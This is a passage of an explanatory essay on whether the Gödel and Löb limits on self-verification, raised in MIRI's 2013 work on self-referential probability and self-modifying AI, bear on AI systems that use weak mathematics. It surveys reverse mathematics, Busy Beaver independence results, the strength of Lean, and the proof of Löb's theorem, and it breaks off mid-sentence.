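# Do results on self-referential probability apply to real AI systems, which need only weak mathematics?

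## The dispute of 2013 and the logic it rests on

A self-referential probability assignment gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about those same probabilities. If the language can express "the probability that this program halts is above one half", the assignment must give that sentence a probability too. Such assignments are an attempt to get around limits that logicians found in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Alfred Tarski showed that a language with enough arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true.

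In March 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had shown that a language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. This mattered to MIRI because an AI that rewrites its own code, or builds another AI, has to judge whether the new system reasons reliably. If it judges by formal proof, Martin Löb's 1955 theorem is an obstacle. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, presented the probability theorem as a new approach to this obstacle, but warned that nobody had yet worked out whether the approach succeeded.

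### The objection from strength

A commenter called smoofra replied that the result was interesting as mathematics and probably beside the point for AI. The main reason was that ZFC, the standard set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work, already seemed "comically overpowered" to smoofra. Reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, deals with many theories much weaker than ZFC that still yield a large share of known theorems. Smoofra thought these would probably cover all the reasoning that anyone needs for physics or for real decisions, and found the idea that physics might depend on something even stronger than ZFC about as believable as P = NP (the hypothesis, which most computer scientists reject, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Smoofra admitted that this was a gut feeling and not evidence,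 and asked why the people at MIRI felt differently. The commenter also raised a separate worry, that the real danger lies in giving an AI the wrong goal.

Three people replied to the point about strength, and none of them defended ZFC. Nisan wrote that the result works for theories as simple as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Yudkowsky saw a different problem, which was that a theory can prove the soundness only of weaker theories, so an agent's mathematical strength has to drop each time it builds a successor. He added that if PA could prove itself sound, that might well be enough for many purposes. Christiano thought the choice between ZFC and another system made little difference.

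"The result" in Nisan's reply is the theorem about probabilities, so the reply shows only that this theorem does not depend on ZFC. Yudkowsky's reply is needed to show that an agent with modest mathematics has a problem for the theorem to solve.

In reply, smoofra made a different point. An agent that cannot prove its own soundness can still *believe* it in the Bayesian sense, by giving it a high probability. As far as smoofra knew, nothing in Gödel's work rules that out.

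The exchange conflates different questions. One is how strong a theory practice needs. The remark about ZFC bears only on that question, and Yudkowsky nearly concedes the point in his aside about PA. Another is how strong a theory must be before the limits of Gödel and Löb apply. That depends on how much the theory can express and prove about its own proofs, not on physics. PA is vastly weaker than ZFC, yet the limits apply to it in full, so an agent doesn't escape them just because ZFC is more than it needs. The objection would succeed only if the mathematics needed in practice were too weak for the limits to apply.

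An agent may not need to vouch for its own reasoning by proof at all. Christiano said later in the thread that he could believe something, and act on it, without believing that the process behind the belief is sane. Similarly, a programmer can build a machine that acts on whatever PA proves, and the machine will run without any theorem that PA is reliable. The limits start to matter once somebody wants that theorem. Yudkowsky assumes that an agent about to build a successor wants some assurance of this kind. The rejoinder about Bayesian belief is that the assurance doesn't have to be a theorem.

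### Five theories, from weak to strong

A formal theory is a set of axioms and fixed rules of proof, stated exactly enough that a computer can check any proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is an axiom, and another for deciding whether a step follows the rules. There may be infinitely many axioms. PA, for instance, has an induction axiom for every formula of arithmetic: if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it.

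The theories below run from weak to strong. Each one can do what the one above it cannot.

| Theory | What it contains | It can | It cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | Addition of whole numbers, without multiplication | Settle every sentence of its own language by a mechanical method | Express multiplication in general |
| Robinson arithmetic (Q) | Basic facts about successor, addition and multiplication, without induction | Express multiplication and prove the result of any particular calculation | Prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers |
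| Elementary arithmetic (EA) | Arithmetic with exponentiation, and induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers ("for all *x* below *n*") | Prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers | Prove that for every *n* there is a number equal to a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Q plus induction for every formula of arithmetic | Prove that all those towers exist | Prove Goodstein's theorem |
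| ZFC | The standard axioms for sets | Prove Goodstein's theorem | Settle the continuum hypothesis |

Goodstein's theorem is a plain statement about whole numbers that PA cannot prove. To build a Goodstein sequence, you write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents in the same form, then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. You then rewrite the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is much further from anything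 a computer could encounter.

A theory's strength is how much it proves. In this dispute, one theory counts as stronger than another if it proves that the other contains no contradiction. ZFC is stronger than PA in this sense, and PA is stronger than EA. The order is looser near the bottom of the table. Q does not extend Presburger arithmetic, because Presburger arithmetic proves that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* and Q does not. Q is ranked higher because it has multiplication, which lets it describe computations, including the computation that checks a proof.

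### How arithmetic comes to be about proofs

Gödel did this by giving every sentence a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The sentence 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1. We can encode this sequence as a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes, which gives $2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 90$. The details of the encoding do not matter as long as a machine can convert sentences to numbers and back. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, so we can encode it in the same way.

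Once sentences and proofs are coded as whole numbers, "*x* is the code of a proof, in the theory *T*, of the sentence with code *y*" is a relation between two numbers that a computer can check. Arithmetic has a formula for this relation, $\mathrm{Prf}_T(x,y)$. The formula for provability, $\mathrm{Prov}_T(y)$, abbreviates "there is an *x* such that $\mathrm{Prf}_T(x,y)$". The notation $\ulcorner S \urcorner$ stands for the code of the sentence *S*, and $T \vdash S$ for "*T* proves *S*".

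The diagonal lemma is the result that lets a theory form sentences about themselves. For any formula $A(x)$ with one free variable there is a sentence *D* such that

$$T \vdash D \leftrightarrow A(\ulcorner D \urcorner).$$

Let diag be the function that takes the code *n* of a formula, replaces the formula's variable with the numeral for *n*, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Let $B(x)$ be the formula $A(\mathrm{diag}(x))$, with code *b*, and let *D* be $B(b)$. Then *D* states that the number $\mathrm{diag}(b)$ has the property *A*. That number is the code of $B(b)$, which is *D* itself.

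For an example, take $A(x)$ to be "*T* does not prove the sentence with code *x*". The lemma supplies the Gödel sentence *G*, with

$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

People often read *G* as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises care with this reading, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The theorems need only the equivalence. Tarski's result also follows from the lemma. If *T* had a formula that correctly picked out the true sentences of its language, the lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is itself not true, and *T* would contradict itself.

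The lemma holds for any formal theory that contains Q, so self-reference is present even if nobody adds it deliberately. An agent that replaces ZFC with a weaker theory will usually still have self-reference.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Consistency is the property of proving no contradiction. With the code in hand, *T* can express its own consistency as the sentence $\neg\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner 0=1 \urcorner)$, or $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ for short. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns this sentence. In words, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. In symbols,

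$$\text{if } T \text{ is consistent, then } T \nvdash \mathrm{Con}(T).$$

"Enough" means enough to reason about *T*'s own proofs. PA has it, while Q is too weak for the usual argument to go through.

Moving to a stronger theory does not solve the problem. ZFC with $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{ZFC})$ added as an axiom proves that ZFC is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. A further axiom can assert the consistency of this new theory, but the theory that results has the same limitation, and so does each one after it. Christiano's remark that the choice of system hardly matters is right in this respect, since strengthening a theory that already has enough arithmetic does not let it prove its own consistency.

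*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, points out that a theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that says it is consistent. According to the chapter, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters for what it implies about other theories. ZFC can prove everything that PA can, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, PA cannot prove the consistency of ZFC either. Yudkowsky's worry is similar, since it concerns what one agent's theory can prove about another agent's theory.

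Such an agent would also want more than consistency. A theory is *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose we add to PA the axiom $\neg\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, the claim that PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, it does not prove $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though its new axiom is false. An agent that relied on this theory would expect a program that searches for contradictions in PA to find one and stop, when the program would actually run for ever.

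How could *T* express its own soundness? The obvious sentence, "everything that *T* proves is true", is not available, because by Tarski's theorem the language has no formula for truth. Logicians use an infinite list of sentences instead, the reflection schema, with one entry for each sentence *S*:

$$\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner S \urcorner) \rightarrow S.$$

Each entry is the claim that if *T* proves *S*, then *S* holds. The entry for 0 = 1 amounts to $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, so Gödel's theorem already prevents *T* from proving the complete list. Löb's theorem determines which entries *T* can prove. In words, if a theory proves "if I prove *S*, then *S*", it already proves *S*. In symbols,

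$$\text{if } T \vdash \mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner S \urcorner) \rightarrow S, \text{ then } T \vdash S.$$

By Löb's theorem, a theory *T* can prove that it is reliable about *S* (that if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true) only if it can prove *S*. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves *S* also proves any conditional that ends in *S*. The theorem assumes that the provability formula has three properties, the derivability conditions, and the natural formula has them once *T* contains enough arithmetic.

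PA proves "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. It does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true", although that conditional is true. Likewise, ZFC does not prove the corresponding conditional for the continuum hypothesis. To accept whatever its successor will prove, an agent needs such conditionals in advance, for sentences that neither of them has proved yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) addresses this difficulty, which it calls the Löbian obstacle.

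## How much mathematics practical reasoning needs

Logicians have tested large parts of smoofra's guess that theories much weaker than ZFC are enough in practice. They did this mostly through reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman outlined at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver in 1974. Stephen Simpson and his students then applied it to a large body of standard mathematics.

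Reverse mathematics starts from a theorem and looks for the axioms needed to prove it, which is the opposite of the usual order. You fix a base theory that is too weak to prove the theorem, and find an axiom that makes the theorem provable when added. Then you add the theorem to the base theory instead and try to prove the axiom. If that works too, the theorem and the axiom are equivalent over the base theory, and no weaker addition would have been enough to prove the theorem.

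The usual base theory is RCA₀. Its language has variables for whole numbers and for sets of whole numbers, and a real number is coded as a sequence of fractions that converges to it. Roughly, RCA₀ proves that a set exists only if a computer program can decide which numbers belong to it. A large share of classical theorems either follow from RCA₀ or are equivalent, over RCA₀, to one of four stronger systems.

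| System | What it adds | A theorem at this level | Arithmetic it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | The base theory | A continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere between | Less than PA |
| WKL₀ | Every infinite tree of finite 0–1 strings has an infinite branch | If a sequence of open intervals covers all the points from 0 to 1, finitely many of them already do | The same as RCA₀ |
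| ACA₀ | A set for every property that a formula about numbers defines | Every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit | The same as PA |
| ATR₀ | Repetition of the ACA₀ step along any well-ordering (an ordering with no infinite descent) | Of two countable well-orderings, one always matches an initial part of the other | More than PA |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Sets defined by a condition on all sets of numbers | Every closed set of real numbers splits into a countable set and a closed set without isolated points | More than ATR₀ |

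It may seem odd that a theorem about limits costs more than RCA₀ can pay. Suppose a program lists the code numbers of all programs that halt, one after another and without repetition, as $f(0), f(1), f(2), \ldots$ Form the sums

$$c_n = 2^{-f(0)} + 2^{-f(1)} + \cdots + 2^{-f(n)}.$$

The sums $c_n$ increase and never exceed 2, so by the theorem they have a limit *c*. Anyone who knew *c* could decide whether program *k* halts by computing the sums until $c - c_n$ is smaller than $2^{-k}$. If *k* is not on the list by then, it never will be, because adding it would push the sum past *c*. No program can decide halting in general, so RCA₀ cannot guarantee that *c* exists. The same method, applied to other lists, yields every set that ACA₀ guarantees.

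All five systems lie far below ZFC, which proves each of them consistent.

### Feferman's case that physics costs no more than PA

PA has no variables for sets, so it cannot directly express theorems about real functions. The mathematics of physics might still need nothing stronger than PA, in the sense that a conservative extension of PA might be enough for it. A theory *U* is a conservative extension of *T* if *U* proves everything that *T* proves, and *T* already proves every theorem of *U* that it can express. *U* can still prove theorems about sets or functions that *T* cannot express.

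ACA₀ is conservative over PA. If PA does not prove some sentence *S* of arithmetic, then some structure satisfies all of PA's axioms but not *S*. We can extend this structure to satisfy the axioms of ACA₀ by taking as its sets the collections of its numbers that formulas of arithmetic define. Its numbers are the same as before, so *S* still fails, and ACA₀ cannot prove *S* either. Since "0 = 1" is a sentence of arithmetic, it follows that ACA₀ is consistent if PA is.

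Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, worked with a more flexible system that he named W after Hermann Weyl, who had rebuilt part of analysis on similarly weak assumptions in 1918. W has real numbers and spaces of functions, and Feferman and Gerhard Jäger proved it conservative over PA. Feferman's *Why a Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (1993) responds to philosophers who argue that we should believe in mathematical objects because our best scientific theories need them. If science needs only W, that argument does not support the large infinities of set theory.

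Feferman conjectured that W is sufficient. In *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, Feferman (1997) reported that he had checked standard textbook functional analysis, up to the spectral theory of bounded self-adjoint operators on a separable Hilbert space. Ordinary quantum mechanics also needs unbounded operators, such as those for position and momentum. His work on these was only preliminary, but he reported no obstacle.

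The objections Feferman had met came from less ordinary physics. One textbook used non-separable spaces for systems with infinitely many degrees of freedom, and Feferman saw no obvious way to handle those in W. A proposed hidden-variable theory of quantum mechanics used non-measurable sets (sets of real numbers too irregular to have a length), and W does not prove that such sets exist. Both proposals were controversial among physicists and philosophers, and the applied mathematician George Papanicolaou told Feferman that he could think of no compelling physical situation where either feature was essential. In *Math and Physics*, Shipman (1998) asked whether the result covers quantum electrodynamics and general relativity. Shipman had also published an argument that some physical models call for large cardinals, axioms of infinity that go beyond ZFC. Feferman had only just seen it and was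 "extremely skeptical". His own standard was the analysis that mathematical physicists use every day.

This is a survey of existing practice, so it doesn't rule out that future physics will need more, but it gives smoofra's guess considerable support. Feferman also credits Simpson's school with showing that much of the same analysis fits into systems conservative over primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA that deals with functions computed by loops whose length is fixed before they start.

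### Theorems about finite objects

Decision procedures, networks and code are finite objects. Friedman's bolder conjecture, recorded in nLab's *Elementary function arithmetic*, is that EA proves every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, whose statement involves only finitary objects. The journal represents mathematics that people pursue for its own sake. Goodstein's theorem is about whole numbers and can't be proved in PA, let alone EA, but it isn't a counterexample because it appeared in a logic journal.

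Jeremy Avigad's survey *Number theory and elementary arithmetic* supports Friedman's conjecture with formal results showing that EA proves many theorems of number theory and combinatorics. A hard test is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Avigad (2002), announcing the survey in a mailing-list post of the same title, thought that logicians were a long way from knowing whether the machinery in Andrew Wiles's proof can be developed in EA. The literature behind that proof uses Grothendieck universes, collections of sets so large that ZFC does not prove they exist. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2023) explains that the proof does not require them, and discusses Colin McLarty's work, which founds Grothendieck's large structures on finite-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers, sets of numbers,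 sets of those sets, and so on through every finite level. This theory is much weaker than ZFC but much stronger than PA, so what logicians have established for Fermat's Last Theorem is still very far from what Friedman conjectured.

Friedman has also spent decades looking for exceptions. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports that he found concrete theorems that even second-order arithmetic, which contains all five systems in the table, cannot prove. The long time it took to find them is some evidence that ordinary work seldom encounters them.

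Some recent results concern theories weaker than EA. Quanta Magazine's *‘Reverse Mathematics’ Illuminates Why Hard Problems Are Hard* (2025) describes work by Lijie Chen, Jiatu Li and Igor Oliveira over a theory called PV₁, which allows induction, roughly, only for properties that a program can check quickly. They studied the equality problem, in which two players each hold a string of *n* bits and communicate to find out whether the strings are the same. In the worst case they must exchange at least *n* bits. The standard proof uses the pigeonhole principle. With fewer than *n* bits there are fewer possible conversations than strings, so two different strings lead to the same conversation, and the players will mistake one for the other. Chen and Li proved the converse over PV₁, that this bound implies the pigeonhole principle. Informally, if some quick function mapped all *n*-bit strings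 to shorter ones without a collision, one player could send the shorter string and beat the bound.

The three researchers also showed that the same version of the pigeonhole principle is equivalent to many other results, including a lower bound on the time a simple kind of computer needs to recognise palindromes. Experts have reason to believe that PV₁ alone does not prove this pigeonhole principle, in which case it proves none of the equivalent results either. This gives a rough lower limit on how weak the mathematics in smoofra's claim can be. A reasoner limited to PV₁ probably could not prove that checking whether two files are equal can require sending a whole file, a fact an engineer might well want to know. Ján Pich, a complexity theorist at Oxford, cautioned in the article that the method reveals little about statements that nobody yet knows how to prove.

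### Programs that ZFC cannot analyse

Even ZFC is too weak to answer some questions about computers and materials. The simplest is whether a program ever halts if it lists all the consequences of ZFC's axioms and stops only when it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first reasonable explicit bound on how small such a program can be. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape and a finite number of internal states, and the number of states measures the size of its program. Their machine has 7,910 states (7,918 in Aaronson's announcement, *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*). To save space, it searches for a counterexample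 to a combinatorial statement of Friedman's instead of searching directly for a contradiction in ZFC. The proof that it runs for ever assumes the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Aaronson found statements of this kind "alien", far from anything he would otherwise have had reason to think about.

Later machines search for contradictions directly. By August 2025 the record was 432 states. That machine uses set theory minus one axiom, but Ligocki and House explain that this makes no difference, because any contradiction in ZFC could be translated into one in the smaller theory. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record fell from 432 to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026, with ChatGPT helping to find some of the machines and Claude helping to formalise the proofs. The wiki lists a separate record of 372 states for PA, but PA cannot settle whether the 215-state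 machine halts either, since PA cannot prove ZFC consistent.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled every machine with five states. Its computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines and shows that any five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps. The smallest size at which ZFC fails to settle some machine is therefore between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot settle some machine with 20 states, and that PA cannot settle some machine with 10. After later discoveries about six-state machines, he said in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his guess.

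Determining whether a six-state machine halts can already be hard in practice. A system built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model found and proved exact rules for the behaviour of 11 such machines, according to a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). Nobody knows whether these 11 machines halt. Their rules resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. This is evidence that questions about short programs can be very hard to answer. The answers may still have undiscovered proofs in a weak theory, so the difficulty doesn't show that strong axioms are needed.

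A real decision is unlikely to depend on whether one of the machines that ZFC cannot settle ever halts, because decisions usually depend on what a program does before some deadline. Whether a machine halts within a trillion steps is a question about a finite calculation, and Robinson arithmetic proves the right answer to every such question, although the proof may be impractically long. ZFC can fail to settle the halting question only when there is no limit on the number of steps. Aaronson also points out that nobody would find such a machine by chance, even by trying random programs for billions of years on a computer the size of the observable universe.

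But an agent might deliberately write a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts if it finds one. If the agent relies on ZFC and asks whether ZFC will ever lead it into a contradiction, it is asking whether that machine halts. So the examples do little to show that engineering or physics needs strong axioms, and the one practical question they raise, whether ZFC is consistent, was already familiar from Gödel's theorem.

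The spectral gap, an example from physics, is the energy difference between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and it affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can take a description of the interactions between neighbouring particles in an infinite two-dimensional lattice and decide whether the lattice has a gap. They designed interactions under which the lattice's lowest-energy state encodes the run of a Turing machine, so the gap depends on whether the machine halts. If the machine searches for contradictions in ZFC, ZFC cannot settle whether that lattice has a gap.

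Real samples are finite, and a computer can approximate the energies of a finite lattice as closely as anyone likes, given enough time, because they are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix. The theorem still matters in practice because a lattice of this kind can behave one way at every size that anyone can simulate and differently at a larger size, so an engineer who extrapolates from small samples could be wrong. Stronger axioms would not remove that risk, since no computable set of true axioms settles every case, so the engineer would do better to measure the material.

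### What a theorem needs and what a tool assumes

The evidence so far mostly favours smoofra, but it concerns the axioms that a theorem needs, and an AI system works with whatever axioms its software has. For much of the AI mathematics of 2025 and 2026, that software is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs for a computer to check. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis *The Type Theory of Lean* shows that Lean's theory is consistent exactly if ZFC stays consistent when we add, for every *n*, an axiom that there are *n* inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinity so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so assuming that even one exists is enough to prove ZFC consistent. Lean's theory is therefore stronger than the theory that smoofra called overpowered.

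Proofs checked in strong proof assistants rarely need the extra strength. The prime number theorem says that the share of primes among the numbers up to *x* is close to $1/\ln x$. EA can prove it, but Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues checked it in a proof assistant whose logic is far stronger than EA (*A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, 2005). Blanchard and colleagues proved the five-state result in Coq, since renamed Rocq, whose theory is stronger than standard set theory. According to BusyBeaverWiki, their proof uses only techniques that standard set theory can formalise.

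There are good reasons to use a strong theory to prove a theorem that a weaker one can prove. Avigad distinguishes two senses of "need". A theorem may not need infinite sets, because it has a proof in EA, while people still need them to understand why it is true. A stronger theory can also give much shorter proofs. PA proves every arithmetical theorem of ACA₀, because ACA₀ is conservative over PA, but the PA proof can be longer by a tower of exponents.

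On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several Lean checkers. Earlier that autumn, Claude had turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code in under two weeks (72news.ru, 2026). Another Anthropic model helped prove a conjecture of Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum speed-ups. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand that proof but considered it correct, and noted that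 it had a Lean version.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be wrong if the formal statement doesn't express the hypothesis or if Lean's theory is inconsistent, as well as in the only case Understanding AI allows, where all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. For this theorem, though, we only need to trust that the theory is consistent. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis were false, the finite record of the machine's run would be a disproof that even Robinson arithmetic could verify. Lean's theory would then contain both a proof and a disproof, and so be inconsistent. The same reasoning covers Fermat's Last Theorem and any other claim that a search for counterexamples will never succeed. A proof that a program does halt requires more trust, because a consistent theory can still prove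 falsely that a program halts.

A designer who followed smoofra's advice could have an AI system search for proofs in Lean and accept only results that it can also derive in PA or EA. The evidence from Feferman and Friedman suggests that the system would lose few theorems that matter in practice, although some proofs might become too long to write down. But the restriction would not help with the question of trust unless Gödel's limit stops applying at some point below PA.

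## How weak a theory can be and still be unable to vouch for itself

Gödel's limit applies to theories far weaker than PA, including Robinson arithmetic (Q). The argument for PA uses Löb's theorem, whose proof shows what a theory must be able to prove about its own proofs. That argument fails for Q, so logicians had to find another.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Let $\Box S$ be short for $\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$, the sentence of arithmetic which expresses that *T* proves *S*. The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three properties of this formula, the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated conditions of this kind in a 1939 textbook, and Löb simplified them. Textbooks usually number them, but descriptive names are easier to follow:

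- Checking: if $T \vdash S$, then $T \vdash \Box S$. Any actual proof of *S* has a code number, and *T* can confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of *S*.
- Combining: $T \vdash \Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$. If you have a proof of *A* → *B* and a proof of *A*, you can write one after the other and add *B* as a last line. *T* must prove that this always works.
- Internal checking: $T \vdash \Box S \to \Box\Box S$. *T* must prove that if there is a proof of *S*, there is also a proof that *S* is provable.

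The argument is modelled on Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". We first assume that the sentence is true. Then what it claims holds, and together with our assumption this implies that Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

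Arithmetic cannot define truth, so Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The step from "provable" back to "true" is not justified in general, so arithmetic does not become inconsistent in the same way. Löb's theorem covers the case where *T* justifies that step for some sentence *S* by proving $\Box S \to S$. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula $\mathrm{Prov}_T(x) \to S$, gives a sentence *D* equivalent to "if *D* is provable, then *S*". *T* then proves each line below.

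| Line | *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $D \leftrightarrow (\Box D \to S)$ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | $D \to (\Box D \to S)$ | Half of line 1 |
| 3 | $\Box(D \to (\Box D \to S))$ | Line 2, by checking |
| 4 | $\Box D \to \Box(\Box D \to S)$ | Line 3, by combining |
| 5 | $\Box D \to (\Box\Box D \to \Box S)$ | Line 4, by combining |
| 6 | $\Box D \to \Box\Box D$ | Internal checking |
| 7 | $\Box D \to \Box S$ | Lines 5 and 6 |
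| 8 | $\Box S \to S$ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | $\Box D \to S$ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | $D$ | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | $\Box D$ | Line 10, by checking |
| 12 | $S$ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold in any theory that meets the conditions, whatever *S* is. Only line 8 uses the assumption that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", and from there *S* follows in four steps. The proof requires internal checking, but only at line 6.

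Gödel's second theorem is the case where *S* is 0 = 1. Since *T* refutes 0 = 1, the conditional $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$ is equivalent in *T* to $\neg\Box(0=1)$, which is $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. So if *T* proves $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, it proves the assumption at line 8, and by line 12 it proves 0 = 1. A theory that meets the conditions and proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent. In this case *D* is equivalent to "*D* is not provable", so it is the Gödel sentence.

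These conditions are sufficient for the theorem, but nothing so far shows that they are necessary. They also don't single out provability. The logician Visser (2026) points out in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* that the formula *x* = *x* meets all of them. Löb's list is also not the only one that works. Hilbert and Bernays gave another, and Kurahashi shows in *A note on derivability conditions* that neither list implies the other. So if a weak theory fails one of Löb's conditions, it doesn't follow that the theory can prove its own consistency.

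### From PA down to polynomial time

PA meets all three conditions. Checking and combining are easy to establish, but internal checking requires a proof inside PA that checking always succeeds, which, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

*Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (Feferman, 1960) settled how to write the provability formula for a theory in general, given a formula that defines its axioms, and applied Gödel's theorem to extensions of PA. It also showed that whether PA can prove its own axioms consistent depends on which defining formula is used. Suppose the formula lists an axiom of PA only if it and all the axioms before it are consistent together. If PA is consistent, this formula picks out exactly PA's axioms. PA can also prove that the listed axioms are consistent, because the list would stop before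 any contradiction could arise.

This does not refute Gödel's theorem, because PA cannot prove that the list includes all of its axioms. Nor could a machine produce the list by following the description, since at each step it would have to establish that no contradiction will ever turn up. *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics* (Franks 2005) quotes Feferman's view that such a formula does not properly express membership in the set of axioms. An agent that offered this proof as evidence of its own consistency would have shown only that the consistent part of its axioms is consistent. The theorems below therefore require a theory to be "computably axiomatised", meaning that a computer can list its axioms from a natural description of them.

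Feferman's result for PA also holds for much weaker theories. Pakhomov (2019) notes in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* that it holds for every computably axiomatised extension of EA plus a principle called collection. Collection guarantees that if every *x* below *n* has some *y* that stands in a certain simple relation to it, then one bound is large enough to cover such a *y* for every *x*. This is useful here because a proof can use many axioms, each of which may need its own evidence that it is an axiom, and all this evidence has to fit into a single number. PA proves every case of collection, and EA plus collection is still far weaker than PA.

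Sam Buss's bounded arithmetic, introduced in 1986, is weaker still. Its basic theory, S¹₂, allows induction only for properties with short, quickly checkable certificates, and only in steps that double a number or double it and add 1. This induction reaches a number in as many steps as it has binary digits. The functions that S¹₂ can define by such properties and prove to have a value for every input are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. S¹₂ cannot prove that $2^x$ exists for every *x*.

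A computer can check a proof in polynomial time, since it only has to compare each line with the axioms and earlier lines. S¹₂ is therefore strong enough for Gödel's argument, and Visser prefers it as a base theory because the reasoning can be repeated there "in a completely natural way". An agent whose mathematics covered only feasible computation would still be unable to prove its own consistency.

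### Why internal checking is hard for weak theories

For internal checking, *T* must prove that for every proof *x* of *S*, there is a second proof that *x* is a proof of *S*. The second proof is longer than *x* because it records the whole check. The amount of extra length matters because *T* must prove that a number coding the second proof exists.

Suppose *x* is 1,000 bits long, so that as a number it is about $2^{1000}$, and suppose the record of the check is as long as the square of that length, a million bits. Its code is then about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or $x^{1000}$. If *x* is 2,000 bits long, the code of the record is about $x^{2000}$. In general, a record whose length is the square of the length of *x* has a code of about

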